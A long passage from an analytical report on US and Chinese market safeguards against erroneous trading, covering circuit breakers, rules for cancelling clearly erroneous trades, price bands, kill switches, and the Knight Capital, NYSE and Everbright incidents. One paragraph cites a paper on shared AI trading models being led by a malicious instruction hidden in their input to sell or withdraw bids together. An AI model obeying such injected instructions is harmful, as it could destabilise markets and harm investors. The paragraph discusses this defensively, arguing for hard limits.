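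On 12 October 2020, CME widened the overnight limit to 7%, to match Level 1, and added a moving limit of 3.5%. It also began reopening the futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that traders have five minutes of futures prices before the share auctions begin.

The two markets still lack coordinated halts outside regular trading hours, according to *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver. The firm wants overnight futures trading to pause and reopen, as it does during the day, instead of getting stuck at a price floor.

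### From pilot to permanent rule

The 2012 circuit breaker rules began as a pilot tied to the price-band pilot. When the bands became permanent in April 2019, the exchanges extended the breakers separately. NYSE described this history in its application to make the breakers permanent (SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021)). It based the application on the MWCB Working Group's review, which the SEC had requested in September 2020.

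Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so the industry had considered making the breakers less sensitive early in the day, such as by starting them at 9:45 or ignoring a 7% fall until then. The group advised against any such change because the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile and bad news could break at 9:29, a minute before the opening.

The group also considered whether a 7% trigger makes people rush to sell before the halt, a "magnet effect" that an SEC advisory subcommittee had warned of in 2016 after a similar experience in China. It saw no sign of one, noting that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would show up in the minutes before a halt, and on 16 March the market traded for only one second before halting. The group's best evidence is from 11 March,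 when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back.

The group made four recommendations:

- The exchanges should make the 2012 rules permanent without changes.
- An independent organisation should calculate a backup S&P 500.
- All markets should keep trades reported after a halt to a minimum.
- Every year, important brokers should take part in a test of a Level 1 or Level 2 halt.

The feed operators already ran four tests a year, but NYSE was the only exchange that required some of its members to take part in one. In a test, firms practise receiving the halt and resume messages and sending orders afterwards. Preparations for a June 2019 test showed that the listing exchanges planned to reopen in different ways on the day after a Level 3 halt. They agreed on a common method in March 2020.

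The SEC did not accept NYSE's first application, because it contained no plan to reassess the breakers over time and did not require NYSE itself to take part in the tests. NYSE added both, and the SEC approved the permanent rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot would have expired. The rule requires the exchanges to send the SEC a report within six months of any halt and to review the breakers whenever the market falls more than 5%, even if trading never stops. Other exchanges, such as NYSE Chicago, applied for the same rule (SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*).

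### Why one firm's failure rarely triggers a halt

A faulty program at one firm usually trades too few stocks to move the whole index by 7%. Knight had short positions in 74 stocks, and those in which the positions were large fell by about 4%. If all 74 had been S&P 500 companies of average weight and had fallen by 4%, the index would have fallen by only about 0.6%. To trigger Level 1 on their own, they would have had to fall by 47% each, and today's price bands would have paused trading in them long before that. Knight was also buying 80 other stocks, which pushed their prices up.

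A program that only buys can never trigger the breaker, because the rules contain no halt for a rising market.

Selling a broad basket of shares comes closer to the 7% threshold. During Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022, an index of European shares fell about 4%.

A single firm is most likely to trigger a market-wide halt by selling index futures on a day when the market is already weak. Waddell & Reed sold futures on such a day in May 2010. When futures become cheaper than the shares in the index, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the fall to all 500 companies. A halt would stop the faulty program's trades along with everyone else's, but it would not disconnect the firm, so the program could start selling again when the market reopened unless someone had switched it off.

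## Cancelling trades after the fact

When no block or halt stops a bad trade in time, an exchange can sometimes cancel it. US exchanges do this only for trades they judge clearly erroneous. The *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* define these broadly, as trades with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the stock itself. The tests that officials apply are much narrower and depend on price, so a firm that means to buy 1,000 shares but buys 100,000 at the market price cannot get the trade cancelled, even though the error is obvious.

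### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a broker means to sell 1,000 warrants (rights to buy a company's shares at a set price) at $8, the price of the last trade, but mistakenly sells them at $6 at 11:00 a.m. Warrants have no price bands, so nothing blocks the sale. The broker has until 11:30 to ask NYSE in writing to review the trade, and the request has to include the trade's time, price and size and explain why it was a mistake. Only members of the exchange can ask, so a private investor has to rely on her broker to do it in time.

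An NYSE official compares the disputed trade's price with a reference price, normally the last sale on any venue before that trade. Here the reference price is $8, and the disputed trade was 25% below it. The table shows how far from the reference price a trade must be before the official can cancel it.

| Reference price, or type of event | Regular hours | Before regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
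| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The threshold for the $8 warrant is 10%, so the sale qualifies. NYSE usually tells the buyer about the request within 30 minutes. The official normally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the request, and must decide before regular trading starts the next day. If the official cancels the trade, the broker gets its warrants back, the buyer gets its $6,000 back, and NYSE removes the trade from the public record.

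Either side can appeal by e-mail within 30 minutes of hearing the decision. The appeal goes to a panel made up of NYSE's chief regulatory officer (or someone that officer chooses) and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the trade. The panel usually rules the same day. If it upholds the decision, NYSE charges a $500 fee to the firm that appealed. The firm can still take the dispute to arbitration.

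An official may accept a request up to an hour after the trade if the price differed from the reference price by more than three times the threshold. The warrant sale would meet that test at $5.50 but not at $6. Officials can also start a review themselves.

The official may consider other factors, such as company news, a recent halt or a system fault, only when fewer than five stocks are involved. If 20 or more stocks are involved, the exchanges agree on a period and a common reference point, then cancel every trade in that period that is at least 30% away from the reference point. Nobody can appeal a ruling that exchanges make together, because the rules give priority to a quick, final answer. FINRA's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* says the same about FINRA's joint rulings.

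### Trades inside the price bands

Until October 2022 these thresholds applied to nearly every US share during regular hours. They did not match the price bands introduced in 2013. For a $60 stock outside the large indices, the bands allowed trades up to 10% from the reference price, but the exchange could cancel trades 3% or more away. A trader could therefore buy at $63 and have the exchange cancel the purchase afterwards.

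Commenters had pointed out the mismatch between the two sets of rules before the bands began, and part of an SEC advisory committee recommended removing it in April 2016. That August the main exchange groups said they would align the rules, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016). They hoped this would attract more buyers and sellers after a pause. There had been 1,529 pauses on 24 August 2015.

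The change took another six years. NYSE Chicago explained it in a filing that forms part of the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022). The exchange argued that the bands offered better protection than cancelling because they prevented bad trades in the first place. A trade inside the bands during regular hours now stands, with exceptions for three situations:

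- The trade has no bands to obey, as with warrants and opening auctions.
- A system fault stops the bands from reaching the market or lets a trade through outside them, or a trade happens after the listing exchange has declared a halt.
- The bands formed around a wrong price after a corporate event such as a share split, a new listing, or a pause that ended without an auction.

The filing illustrates the last of these with a company that merges every ten of its shares into one. Its stock closed at $5, so each new share should be worth $50. If the stock opens at $5 by mistake, its bands will be $4.50 and $5.50, and people can trade within them at a tenth of the right price. The exchange may then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

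The 2022 change also removed an official's power to cancel trades that resulted from a malfunction in the exchange's own systems. That power had let the official use a lower percentage than usual in extraordinary circumstances.

If Knight's router failed today, nearly all of its trades would stand. The price bands would block trades at the most extreme prices, such as those in Wizzard Software, so Knight would lose less on a few small stocks. But Knight could not undo the millions of trades at ordinary prices that made up most of its position.

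Outside regular hours the exchanges still use the old thresholds. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) shows that Nasdaq will also rely on its rules for cancelling trades during its new night session. If it uses its pre-market percentages, it could cancel a night trade in a $60 stock at 15% from the last price, because the trade was more than 6% away, even though it was inside the fixed 20% bands. That would bring back the mismatch between price bands and cancellation thresholds that the exchanges spent years removing.

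### From the flash crash to Knight's six stocks

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled trades in 326 securities. There was no fixed threshold when the trades took place, so they chose one that afternoon and cancelled trades at least 60% away from the pre-crash price. Someone who had sold a $40 stock at $16 got it back, while someone who had sold it at $17 lost $23 a share.

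In a June 2010 filing, NYSE proposed replacing a section of its rule, "Unusual Circumstances and Joint Market Rulings", with one on events involving 20 or more stocks. The SEC approved the new rules for all exchanges on 10 September, to set clearer standards and "curtail discretion", according to the Federal Register.

Knight's failure was the first well-known test of those rules. NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Mondo Visione listed a cutoff price for each. NYSE cancelled trades at or above the cutoff in four of the stocks, and at or below it in the other two. Wizzard Software was one of the four, with a cutoff of $4.68, so a purchase at $4.67 stood.

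The list gives prices without a percentage, but they fit the 30% threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks. Wizzard's cutoff of $4.68 is exactly 30% above $3.60, which is near its $3.50 close the night before. A 10% threshold would imply a reference price of about $4.25, which is much harder to explain. The rules also required 30%, because Knight had disturbed far more than 20 stocks.

The threshold rises with the number of stocks affected, which worked against Knight. Had the same fault affected four stocks, the exchange could have cancelled trades 10% away from the reference price, or less for expensive shares. Manitowoc, which rose 14%, and Level 3, which fell 15%, might then have qualified. The higher threshold is sensible because undoing trades in 154 stocks would have upset the books of a large part of the market on the same morning, rather than inconveniencing a few firms.

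Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled, but the SEC refused to go beyond the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), by the advocacy group Better Markets. A decade earlier, when Knight mistakenly sold 1 million of its own shares, officials agreed to void the trades, and the firm suffered almost no consequences.

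Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, defended the refusal at an industry meeting that autumn. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, and she wanted firms to learn that the SEC was serious about the limits on cancelling trades. The SEC had no concrete plan to change those limits.

The first reports of the six cancellations came late in the day, and HPPR (2012), a radio station, carried them at 3:55 p.m., five minutes before the close. If NYSE had decided only shortly before, Knight spent most of the trading day unwinding its position without being certain which trades would stand. Because the published threshold was 30%, Knight could at least have guessed that nearly all of them would.

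### When the exchange or the data feed is at fault

Knight was at fault for its own bad trades, but on 24 January 2023 NYSE caused the bad prices by mistakenly skipping the opening auctions in 2,824 stocks. Without an auction price, the first trade in each stock set its price bands. Nothing limited the price of that trade, or of the trades that followed before the bands arrived on the public feed.

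Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023) reprints NYSE's explanation of what it cancelled. A trade had to meet two conditions:

1. It took place after 9:30:00 but before the stock's bands arrived.
2. Its price was further from the last sale than the percentage the bands would have allowed.

Under this test, NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks. It processed most of the cancellations that day and the rest the next, so some traders had to wait overnight for correct records.

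Trades made after the price bands arrived could not be cancelled, even where a bad first trade had set the bands at the wrong prices. In the 84 stocks that paused, NYSE marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant. This kept them out of the day's official high and low prices but did not cancel them, so investors who had sold at those prices did not get their shares back.

Members could claim compensation instead. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) states that NYSE paid them more than $5.77 million. Global Trading's *NYSE trading glitch triggers lawsuits* (2023) reported that some experts put the cost to brokers and private investors at eight figures, or at least $10 million. If they were right, NYSE covered at most a little over half of that cost. An internal NYSE panel decided each claim, and private investors could expect to recover only a fraction of their losses,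 if anything.

In the failure of 3 June 2024, NYSE-listed stocks began to pause for no good reason shortly before 9:45 a.m. Around 9:50, about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had been trading at around $622,000, went through at $185.10, according to Fortune (2024). NYSE halted the stock and later cancelled all trades in it between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30.

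That figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, so NYSE appears to have used the 3% threshold for shares above $50 that have no working bands, rather than Berkshire's normal 10% band.

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which oversees the public feed for NYSE-listed stocks, said that its problems with price bands "may have been related to a new software release". Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the CTA had gone back to the previous version. Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading was not convinced, and asked in a post carried by Markets Media (2024) how trades could have happened at such prices without first using up the better orders waiting in the market, even if the bands were wrong.

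The larger losses came after the halt. In *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, a letter to the SEC, the chief executive of Interactive Brokers writes that the last price on the public feed was still about $185 because NYSE had not yet cancelled the bad trades (Galik, 2024). Private investors, including some of his firm's clients, saw that price and sent in market orders. Many presumably expected to pay about $185 for a share worth more than $600,000.

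At 11:35:54 the stock reopened at $648,000, about 4% above its price before the fault, although there had been no news about the company. It reached $741,971.39 within 98 seconds. The price bands, which were 10% wide and based on the newest trades, moved up with it. A few seconds later the price fell by more than $100,000. Someone who bought one share at the peak was down about $111,000 when the stock closed at $631,110.

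Interactive Brokers asked NYSE and the other exchanges to cancel the high-priced purchases. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to, because the trades were inside the bands. Galik puts the losses at tens of millions of dollars, shared among investors, brokers that compensated their customers, and NYSE and the affiliate that operates the feed, which paid some firms after complaints. His firm lost money that day, so he had an interest in a different rule, but he is right that the rule leaves a gap. The exchanges cancelled the sales at $185 but not the purchases at $741,971, although both resulted from the same fault.

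Cancelling trades also doesn't help people who couldn't trade because of a false pause. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, asked that day how anyone could cancel a halt afterwards.

### Fixed thresholds or discretion

The case for cancelling is strongest when the price is absurd. Someone who sold a Berkshire share at $185.10 stood to lose more than $620,000 because of a fault in someone else's software, and the buyer had done nothing to earn the gain. Investors who fear such losses may keep their money out of the market.

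But cancelling also hurts people who trade in good faith, particularly those who buy when prices are falling. Suppose a stock drops from $40 to $30 in a minute. A trader buys 10,000 shares at $30 and sells them at $36 as the price recovers, for a gain of $60,000. If the exchange then cancels only her purchase, she has sold 10,000 shares she does not own. With the stock at $38, she must pay $380,000 to replace shares she sold for $360,000, which turns her gain into a $20,000 loss. Traders who can't tell which purchases will stand may decide not to buy when prices are falling, which is when sellers most need buyers.

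A hedge can go wrong in the same way. If a trader buys $300,000 of a share fund and sells $300,000 of index futures against it, a fall in the market costs her little. If the stock exchange then cancels the fund purchase, the futures sale still stands, because it was made on another market with its own rules. She loses money if the market rises, and a 4% rise before she hears of the cancellation would cost her $12,000. After NYSE's 2023 failure, Gary DeWaal, a lawyer at Katten, told Bloomberg that traders often take further positions automatically because of a trade, and that a cancellation leaves them with positions that no longer make sense (Katten (2023)).

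After Knight's failure, the Industry Working Group wrote in *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012) that the rules on cancelling trades "must remain metric-based". It thought that giving officials more discretion would create uncertainty and so make market disruptions more likely and more severe. The group had discussed changing some of the percentages in the rules, but it recommended no major changes beyond fitting the rules to the coming price bands. Its members included large trading firms, which benefited from certainty because they would often be on the other side of a mistaken order. Certainty also benefits ordinary investors who happen to have bought from a faulty program.

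Galik argues the opposite, that exchanges should be able to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, because markets are too complex for anyone to foresee every way that prices can go wrong. To prevent overuse, he suggests that several exchanges might have to agree to a cancellation.

Going back to the older thresholds would not have been enough on 3 June. They compare a trade with the last sale before it, and the last sale before the reopening was at the false price of about $185. During the climb, each trade was probably close to the one before. An official would have had to choose a fairer reference price, and any choice would have moved money between buyers who had sent careless orders and sellers who had done nothing wrong.

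Two of Galik's other suggestions would avoid that choice by blocking bad trades before they happen. For stocks above $10,000, he would narrow the bands to 5% or $25,000, whichever is less. Berkshire's first upper band after the reopening would then have been $673,000 instead of $712,800. He would also base the reference price partly on the last orderly price before the fault, whose influence would fade over five to ten minutes.

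The simplest improvement, which appears in a footnote to Galik's letter, would have been for NYSE to cancel the $185 trades and correct the feed before it reopened the stock. Many of the people waiting to buy might then have withdrawn their orders. NYSE had nearly two hours to do both, but by Galik's account it cancelled the trades only shortly before 4:00 p.m.

For a fault like Knight's, the fixed thresholds seem right, because the firm that caused the trades pays for them and other firms can rely on what they have bought. Where an exchange or the feed is at fault, compensation is fairer than wider powers to cancel, because it leaves innocent traders' positions alone and puts the cost on the organisation that made the mistake. But compensation works only if the exchange pays enough, and at NYSE the exchange's own panel decides the amount.

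## How the layers act on one another

Under today's rules, nearly all of Knight's trades would stand, so a firm in its position would depend on earlier stops. Several of these did not exist in 2012, and they would have acted on Knight's router at very different times.

### Knight's failure under today's rules

The table below replays the failure with each layer acting alone, as if the others had not worked. It assumes that:

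- Knight's position grew at a steady rate. It reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), or about $2.46 million a second.
- Limits count long and short positions together and block new orders as soon as the firm reaches them.
- The $2 million limit is the one Knight had set on its 33 Account. The $100 million limits are made up.

| Layer | What it measures | When it would trip | What would remain |
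|---|---|---|---|
| Check after the router | Child orders against the size of their parent order | At the first order beyond that size | No unwanted position |
| 33 Account limit, if it blocked orders | Trades that match no customer order | 0.8 seconds | $2 million |
| Firm-wide capital limit of $100 million | The firm's position and open orders | 41 seconds | $100 million |
| $100 million limit at one exchange that receives every order | The firm's trades and open orders there | 41 seconds | $100 million |
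| $100 million limit at each of five exchanges that share the orders equally | The same, counted separately | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $500 million |
| Kill switch that staff use when NYSE calls at 9:35 | Staff's own judgment | 5 minutes | $740 million |
| NSCC's Limit Monitoring | The firm's trading across the market | Soon after the limit, but only as a warning | Depends on staff |
| Price bands | Each stock's price against its recent average | In at most about 75 of 154 stocks | More than $3.4 billion |
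| Market-wide circuit breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 | Never | $6.65 billion |
| Cancelling trades | Price of each trade | Afterwards, for very few trades | Nearly all of the $6.65 billion |

At Knight's loss rate of about 7%, a $100 million position would have cost it about $7 million, and a $500 million position about $35 million. A stop within a minute would probably have saved its reputation too. Knight took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

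The weakest assumption is that the position grew at a steady rate. The SEC did not say how it grew from minute to minute, and NYSE's volume that morning suggests that it grew slowly at first. At a tenth of the average rate, the $100 million limit would have taken nearly seven minutes to trip, but the position would still have been $100 million. A limit on size works equally well at any speed, whereas if staff need five minutes to act, a faster fault leaves a larger position.

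Delayed data weaken the limits much more than speed does. If the data behind a limit arrive a minute late, Knight's router adds another $148 million before the block takes effect, more than the $100 million limit. A block that relied on Knight's slow PMON screen might have come too late.

Warnings before a limit was reached would have given staff almost no time to respond. The exchange limits DTCC described trigger their last alert at 90% of the limit. With a $100 million limit, that alert would have come four seconds before the shutdown.

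The Industry Working Group reached a similar conclusion about exchange limits in 2012. It wrote that preliminary data indicated its proposed limit on net exposure would have helped in recent events, but its letter gave no figures.

Price bands would have been triggered for only some of the stocks. The narrowest band for most shares is 5%, and the SEC counted 75 stocks that moved more than that. If that count is complete, at most 75 stocks could have reached a band. If all 75 had 10% bands, only the 37 that moved more than 10% could have reached one.

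The true number would probably be lower, because the bands follow the price. A stock that climbs 10% evenly over 45 minutes is never more than 2% from its reference price. The cruder breakers in place in 2012 paused only five stocks.

At least 79 of the 154 stocks would have kept trading. If Knight's position was spread evenly across all 154, those 79 accounted for $3.4 billion of it. Knight would also have kept the positions it had built in the other stocks before they paused, and its router could have resumed trading them when they reopened.

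### When a pause traps a position

A trading pause helps a firm whose faulty program is still running. Knight's position grew by an average of about $16,000 a second in each stock, so a five-minute pause in one stock would have prevented about $4.8 million of that growth. Once the firm has stopped its program, a pause hurts it, because it now wants to trade and can't.

Suppose Knight had switched off its router while ten of the stocks it had bought were paused at their upper bands. Its average long position was about $44 million a stock, so it would have been unable to sell about $440 million of shares for at least five minutes. It could still have bought back the stocks it had sold short, but those short positions protected it against a general fall in the market. If it had closed $440 million of them and the market had then fallen 1%, it would have lost $4.4 million more than if it had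 kept them.

A firm that cannot sell its shares because trading in the stock is paused can wait and close both sides of its trade together, or it can sell index futures against the shares. The futures market stays open during a pause in a single stock but closes in a market-wide halt, so a firm that has just switched itself off is left with its whole position and no way to hedge it.

Other traders can also keep a price moving after the faulty orders stop. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) studies this with simulated traders. In its model, erroneous sell orders start and finish at fixed times. Each trader has an estimate of the stock's fair price and starts placing stop-loss orders, which sell to limit a loss, when the market price falls a certain margin below that estimate. The margin varies from trader to trader.

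The chance that a trader's order becomes a stop-loss sale falls steadily to zero over the trader's stop-loss period. If it starts at 20% and the period lasts 1,000 steps, it is 10% after 500 steps. These sales can continue after the erroneous orders have ended, so a firm may be trying to sell its position while other traders' stop-loss orders are still pushing the price down.

The simulation compares price limits and circuit breakers with a market that has neither. The erroneous orders last a fixed time, so the simulation does not test how much a kill switch would help by ending them sooner.

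### When a kill switch moves the price

A market maker's kill switch also cancels its good orders, including the bids that other people rely on to sell. Suppose a large company's stock trades at $20, so its lower price band is $19.00. One market maker is bidding $19.99 for 5,000 shares. The only lower bids are for 300 shares at $19.60 and some more at $18.80.

The market maker's kill switch cancels its bid because of a fault in a different stock. A customer then places a market order to sell 1,000 shares. She sells 300 at $19.60, but the next bid, at $18.80, is outside the band. If the exchange displays her other 700 shares for sale at $19.00, the bottom of the band, the stock enters a limit state. Unless someone buys those shares within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses, even though there has been no news about it and no faulty orders in it.

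Knight's failure gives some evidence of how much a missing market maker matters. *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study by Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, examined all the stocks for which Knight was designated market maker. These stocks became harder to trade in the two days before another firm took over, even those Knight had traded little during the glitch. Knight was short of money but had not been cut off completely, so a full halt might have had a larger effect.

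The damage also spread to the options market. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) examines a large broker's erroneous orders, which its subtitle identifies as Knight's. The gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Firms that sell options usually hedge by trading the shares, so they charge more when they are unsure what the shares will cost.

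One firm's stop can also set off another's. Suppose three market makers each own 100,000 shares of the $20 stock, and their kill switches trip at losses of $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000. An ordinary seller pushes the price down by 20 cents, and the first firm's switch cancels its bids. With fewer buyers, the price falls another 20 cents and the second switch trips. The third trips after another 20-cent fall. Each switch protects its own firm, but together they remove three buyers from a falling market. Some firms withdrew in the same way during the flash crash of 2010.

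This is more likely if the firms depend on the same software or data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers trading and market-making systems that share one AI model. False market data or a malicious instruction hidden in the model's input could make them all sell, or all withdraw their bids, at the same moment. An attacker could do this when the market was already weak. The paper argues that the possible damage is unlimited unless a control prevents the trades in advance, such as a hard limit on the systems' combined orders, a kill switch for synchronised action, or position limits that the systems cannot exceed.

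The argument is theoretical, but limits set firm by firm do leave a gap. Ten firms with limits of $100 million each could sell $90 million of shares apiece, $900 million in total, without any of them breaching its limit. A combined limit would stop that, but no US exchange or clearing house now runs one across firms. It would not help if the firms withdrew their bids, because a limit on orders cannot make a firm place them.

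### One bad price in several layers

Several layers use the same prices, so they are not fully independent. Suppose a fault in the public feed shows a $40 stock at $4. A firm whose program has bought a million shares now appears to hold $4 million of stock instead of $40 million, so a $10 million position limit does not stop it. The firm's 5% price collar rejects sensible orders at $40 and accepts orders at $4. If the feed's operator calculates price bands from the same false trades, the bands also form around $4.

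Limits on the number of shares or messages would still work without a price, so a firm can protect itself with little effort by having at least one such hard limit. It should also block an order when the price is missing, which Citigroup's system in London did not do in 2022.

A runaway program's own traffic can weaken several layers at once by slowing the monitoring screen, the firm's connection to the exchange and the cancellation requests, unless the firm runs its kill switch on separate machines. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021), an editorial by a former bank trader, warns that a system that runs smoothly with five stocks in a simulation may not do so with 500 in the real market, and that critical actions such as the kill switch could fail as a result.

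### Everbright's two minutes

On 16 August 2013 a fault at Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, flooded the market with unintended orders in two minutes, much less time than Knight's router took. The firm's strategic investment department was using a new program to profit from small price differences between a share fund and the shares it holds. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reported that the firm had used the program for fewer than 15 trading days. According to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the firm had not tested the program enough and had never brought the department into its internal risk control system.

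Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case from Northwest Normal University on defects in internal control, reproduces the firm's report. One part of the program created orders and another sent them to the exchange. At 11:02 a trader released a batch worth at most 2 million yuan. Three minutes later the program created 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. The trader's daily limit was 80 million yuan, but the part that sent the orders did not properly check the available money for this type of order.

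Everbright's president gave a simpler account, quoted in Beijing Review (2013). He said the program did not receive the usual reply to an order at 11:02 and mistakenly repeated the order. He put that order at 80 million yuan, which was the trader's limit for the whole day according to the written report.

Everbright's orders came to 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), of which 7.27 billion ($1.2 billion) traded. The orders averaged about 900,000 yuan each, so Everbright's limit, if it had worked, would have let through about 90 of the 26,082. Like Knight, Everbright had set a sensible limit that did not block its orders.

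The table follows the day, mostly from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The unintended orders start to reach the exchange |
| 11:06 | The exchange traces the buying to Everbright's own account |
| 11:07 | The exchange phones Everbright, where the trader cancels the remaining orders and stops the program |
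| 11:10 | The exchange contacts the futures exchange |
| 11:44 | The exchange tells the public that its own systems are working normally |
| 11:45 | The exchange warns the clearing house |
| 12:00 | Everbright tells the exchange that its trading system may be at fault |
| 13:00 | The exchange suspends trading in Everbright's own shares |
| 14:19 | Everbright tells the public |
| 15:00 | The exchange confirms that all the trades stand |

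The exchange's monitoring was quick, but Everbright's trades were too fast for a telephone call to have prevented much of the buying or the rise in the main Shanghai index. In about two minutes, Everbright bought shares at roughly $10 million a second, four times Knight's average rate. The index was up 5.96% by 11:07.

It is also unclear how much the trader's cancellation achieved. All the orders were of a type that trades immediately at the five best prices, with any unfilled part then lapsing, so most of the 16 billion yuan that did not trade probably lapsed automatically. The title of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests a cruder method than the firm reported.

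The exchange did not block the orders because each order was within its rules on price and size, and because brokers' own orders reached it through the same gateways as their clients'. It said that thousands of orders from one faulty program looked much like 100,000 clients each buying 70,000 yuan of shares. Chinese exchanges checked that sellers owned their shares but left brokers and banks to check that buyers had the money, so when a broker bought shares for itself, no one outside the firm checked that it could pay.

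The other layers did little. Shanghai had no circuit breaker, only a 10% daily limit on each stock's price moves, which let trading continue at the limit price. The exchange decided not to close the market because its legal power to do so was unclear and the abnormal trading had been short. Index futures were also due to settle that day, so a closure would have disrupted the futures market. Everbright asked the exchange to cancel the trades, according to the South China Morning Post's *Everbright 'fat finger' error sparks mad rally in Shanghai*, but the exchange held them valid.

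### What nobody told investors

The index fell back to 1% above the previous day's close by 11:15, then climbed to 3.2% above it by the lunch break at 11:30. Everbright's faulty orders had ended by then, so other investors caused the second rise. Some had heard that the government was about to announce good news for banks, and others suspected a fault at the exchange or a mistyped order. At 11:44 the exchange ruled out a fault in its own systems, but investors still didn't know which of the other explanations was right.

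*The Chinese Stock Markets on Trial* (Han, Cui and Meng, 2015) found that buyers and sellers remained plentiful after the error, but that prices swung widely because investors kept changing their minds about its cause. It linked this to information cascades, in which people copy others instead of relying on what they know. *Fat‐Finger Trade and Market Quality* (Gao, Liu and Wu, 2016) was less favourable about liquidity, finding both the share and futures markets excessively volatile and illiquid, with index returns that were predictable for a short time.

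Everbright made things worse by not disclosing the error promptly. At 12:42, after the firm had told the exchange about a possible fault, its board secretary denied reports of a 7 billion yuan error. The public learned the truth more than three hours after the exchange had identified the buyer, and the market was open for 103 minutes of that time.

A US-style pause would have given investors time to think, but they might not have learned anything useful from it. Pause messages do not include the cause, which could be company news, a careless order or a broken program. When dozens of stocks pause together, traders may suspect the exchange or the data feed before they suspect one firm. A fault at the exchange did cause the pauses in January 2023, and NYSE still needed more than half an hour to find it.

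Everbright also had a position it could not sell, because Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them. This rule had the same effect as a pause until the next day. Before lunch the trader had sold 253 index futures contracts as a hedge, as the firm's rules required after a system failure. Around noon four senior staff decided to sell more. That afternoon Everbright sold another 6,877 contracts. It also converted some of its shares into fund units, which it could sell the same day, and sold nearly 1.9 billion yuan of them.

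The CSRC ruled that the afternoon's trades were insider trading because Everbright knew why the price had risen and the public did not. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, reported a fine of 523 million yuan ($85.7 million) and life bans for four managers. According to Zhang, the total was 87.21 million yuan of unlawful gains plus a penalty of five times that amount. Asian Legal Business reported that one of the four sued the regulator and lost.

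The ruling seems fair to the investors who bought during the rally and could not sell until the next trading day. But it leaves a firm with a difficult choice between hedging before it announces the fault, and so profiting from what others don't know, and announcing first, which lets other traders guess what it must sell and sell before it does.

A short announcement that the firm has had a fault and stopped its program would avoid most of this problem, because it need not give the size or direction of the position. In Shanghai, keeping the size secret did little good anyway, since the rumour of a 7 billion yuan error was already circulating at 11:47.

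### Who has to tell whom

When one layer trips, the organisations that run the others may not hear about it. In the US, notice works roughly as follows.

| What happens | Who gets automatic or required notice | Who may not hear |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own limit blocks its orders | The firm's staff | Exchanges and the clearing house |
| An exchange limit cuts a firm off | The firm | The other exchange groups |
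| A firm passes its limit at NSCC | The firm, or the member that clears its trades | Exchanges |
| A price band or market-wide breaker halts trading | Everyone on the public feed | Everyone, as to which firm is responsible |
| An exchange's own systems fail | The SEC and affected members | Investors, until a member or the exchange tells them |

While a faulty program is running, the most dangerous gap is the one between exchanges. If NYSE had cut the firm off after 41 seconds and Knight's router had sent the orders elsewhere, each further minute would have added as much as $148 million to the position. A shared limit like the one DTCC proposed would close this gap better than the Industry Working Group's confidential notice, because it would block the orders without anyone having to read a message.

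The clearing house also needs to know early, since it may have to complete the firm's trades if the firm cannot pay. In Shanghai, brokers had to pay for their shares the next day. The stock exchange and the futures exchange had agreed on a procedure beforehand, so the stock exchange contacted the futures exchange four minutes after tracing the orders, but it took 39 minutes to telephone the clearing house.

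A call also has to reach someone who can act. When the Shanghai exchange called Everbright at 11:07, the people it reached, including the compliance head, were out of the office or did not know enough to act. A year earlier, the Industry Working Group had recommended that firms agree on who handles such calls and that exchanges keep the right contact details. Doing so costs almost nothing and could save hundreds of millions of dollars in a slower failure like Knight's.

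Regulators can also stop a firm, though usually only after the faulty trades have been made. The CSRC froze Everbright's trading for its own account, and the futures exchange barred it from opening new positions in index futures (CNN, 2013). These orders prevented the firm from restarting the program before anyone understood the fault. But a ban on new futures positions also takes away a hedge that a firm with unsellable shares may need. A regulator that wants to stop a faulty program without adding to the firm's losses should therefore let the firm keep making supervised trades that reduce its exposure.

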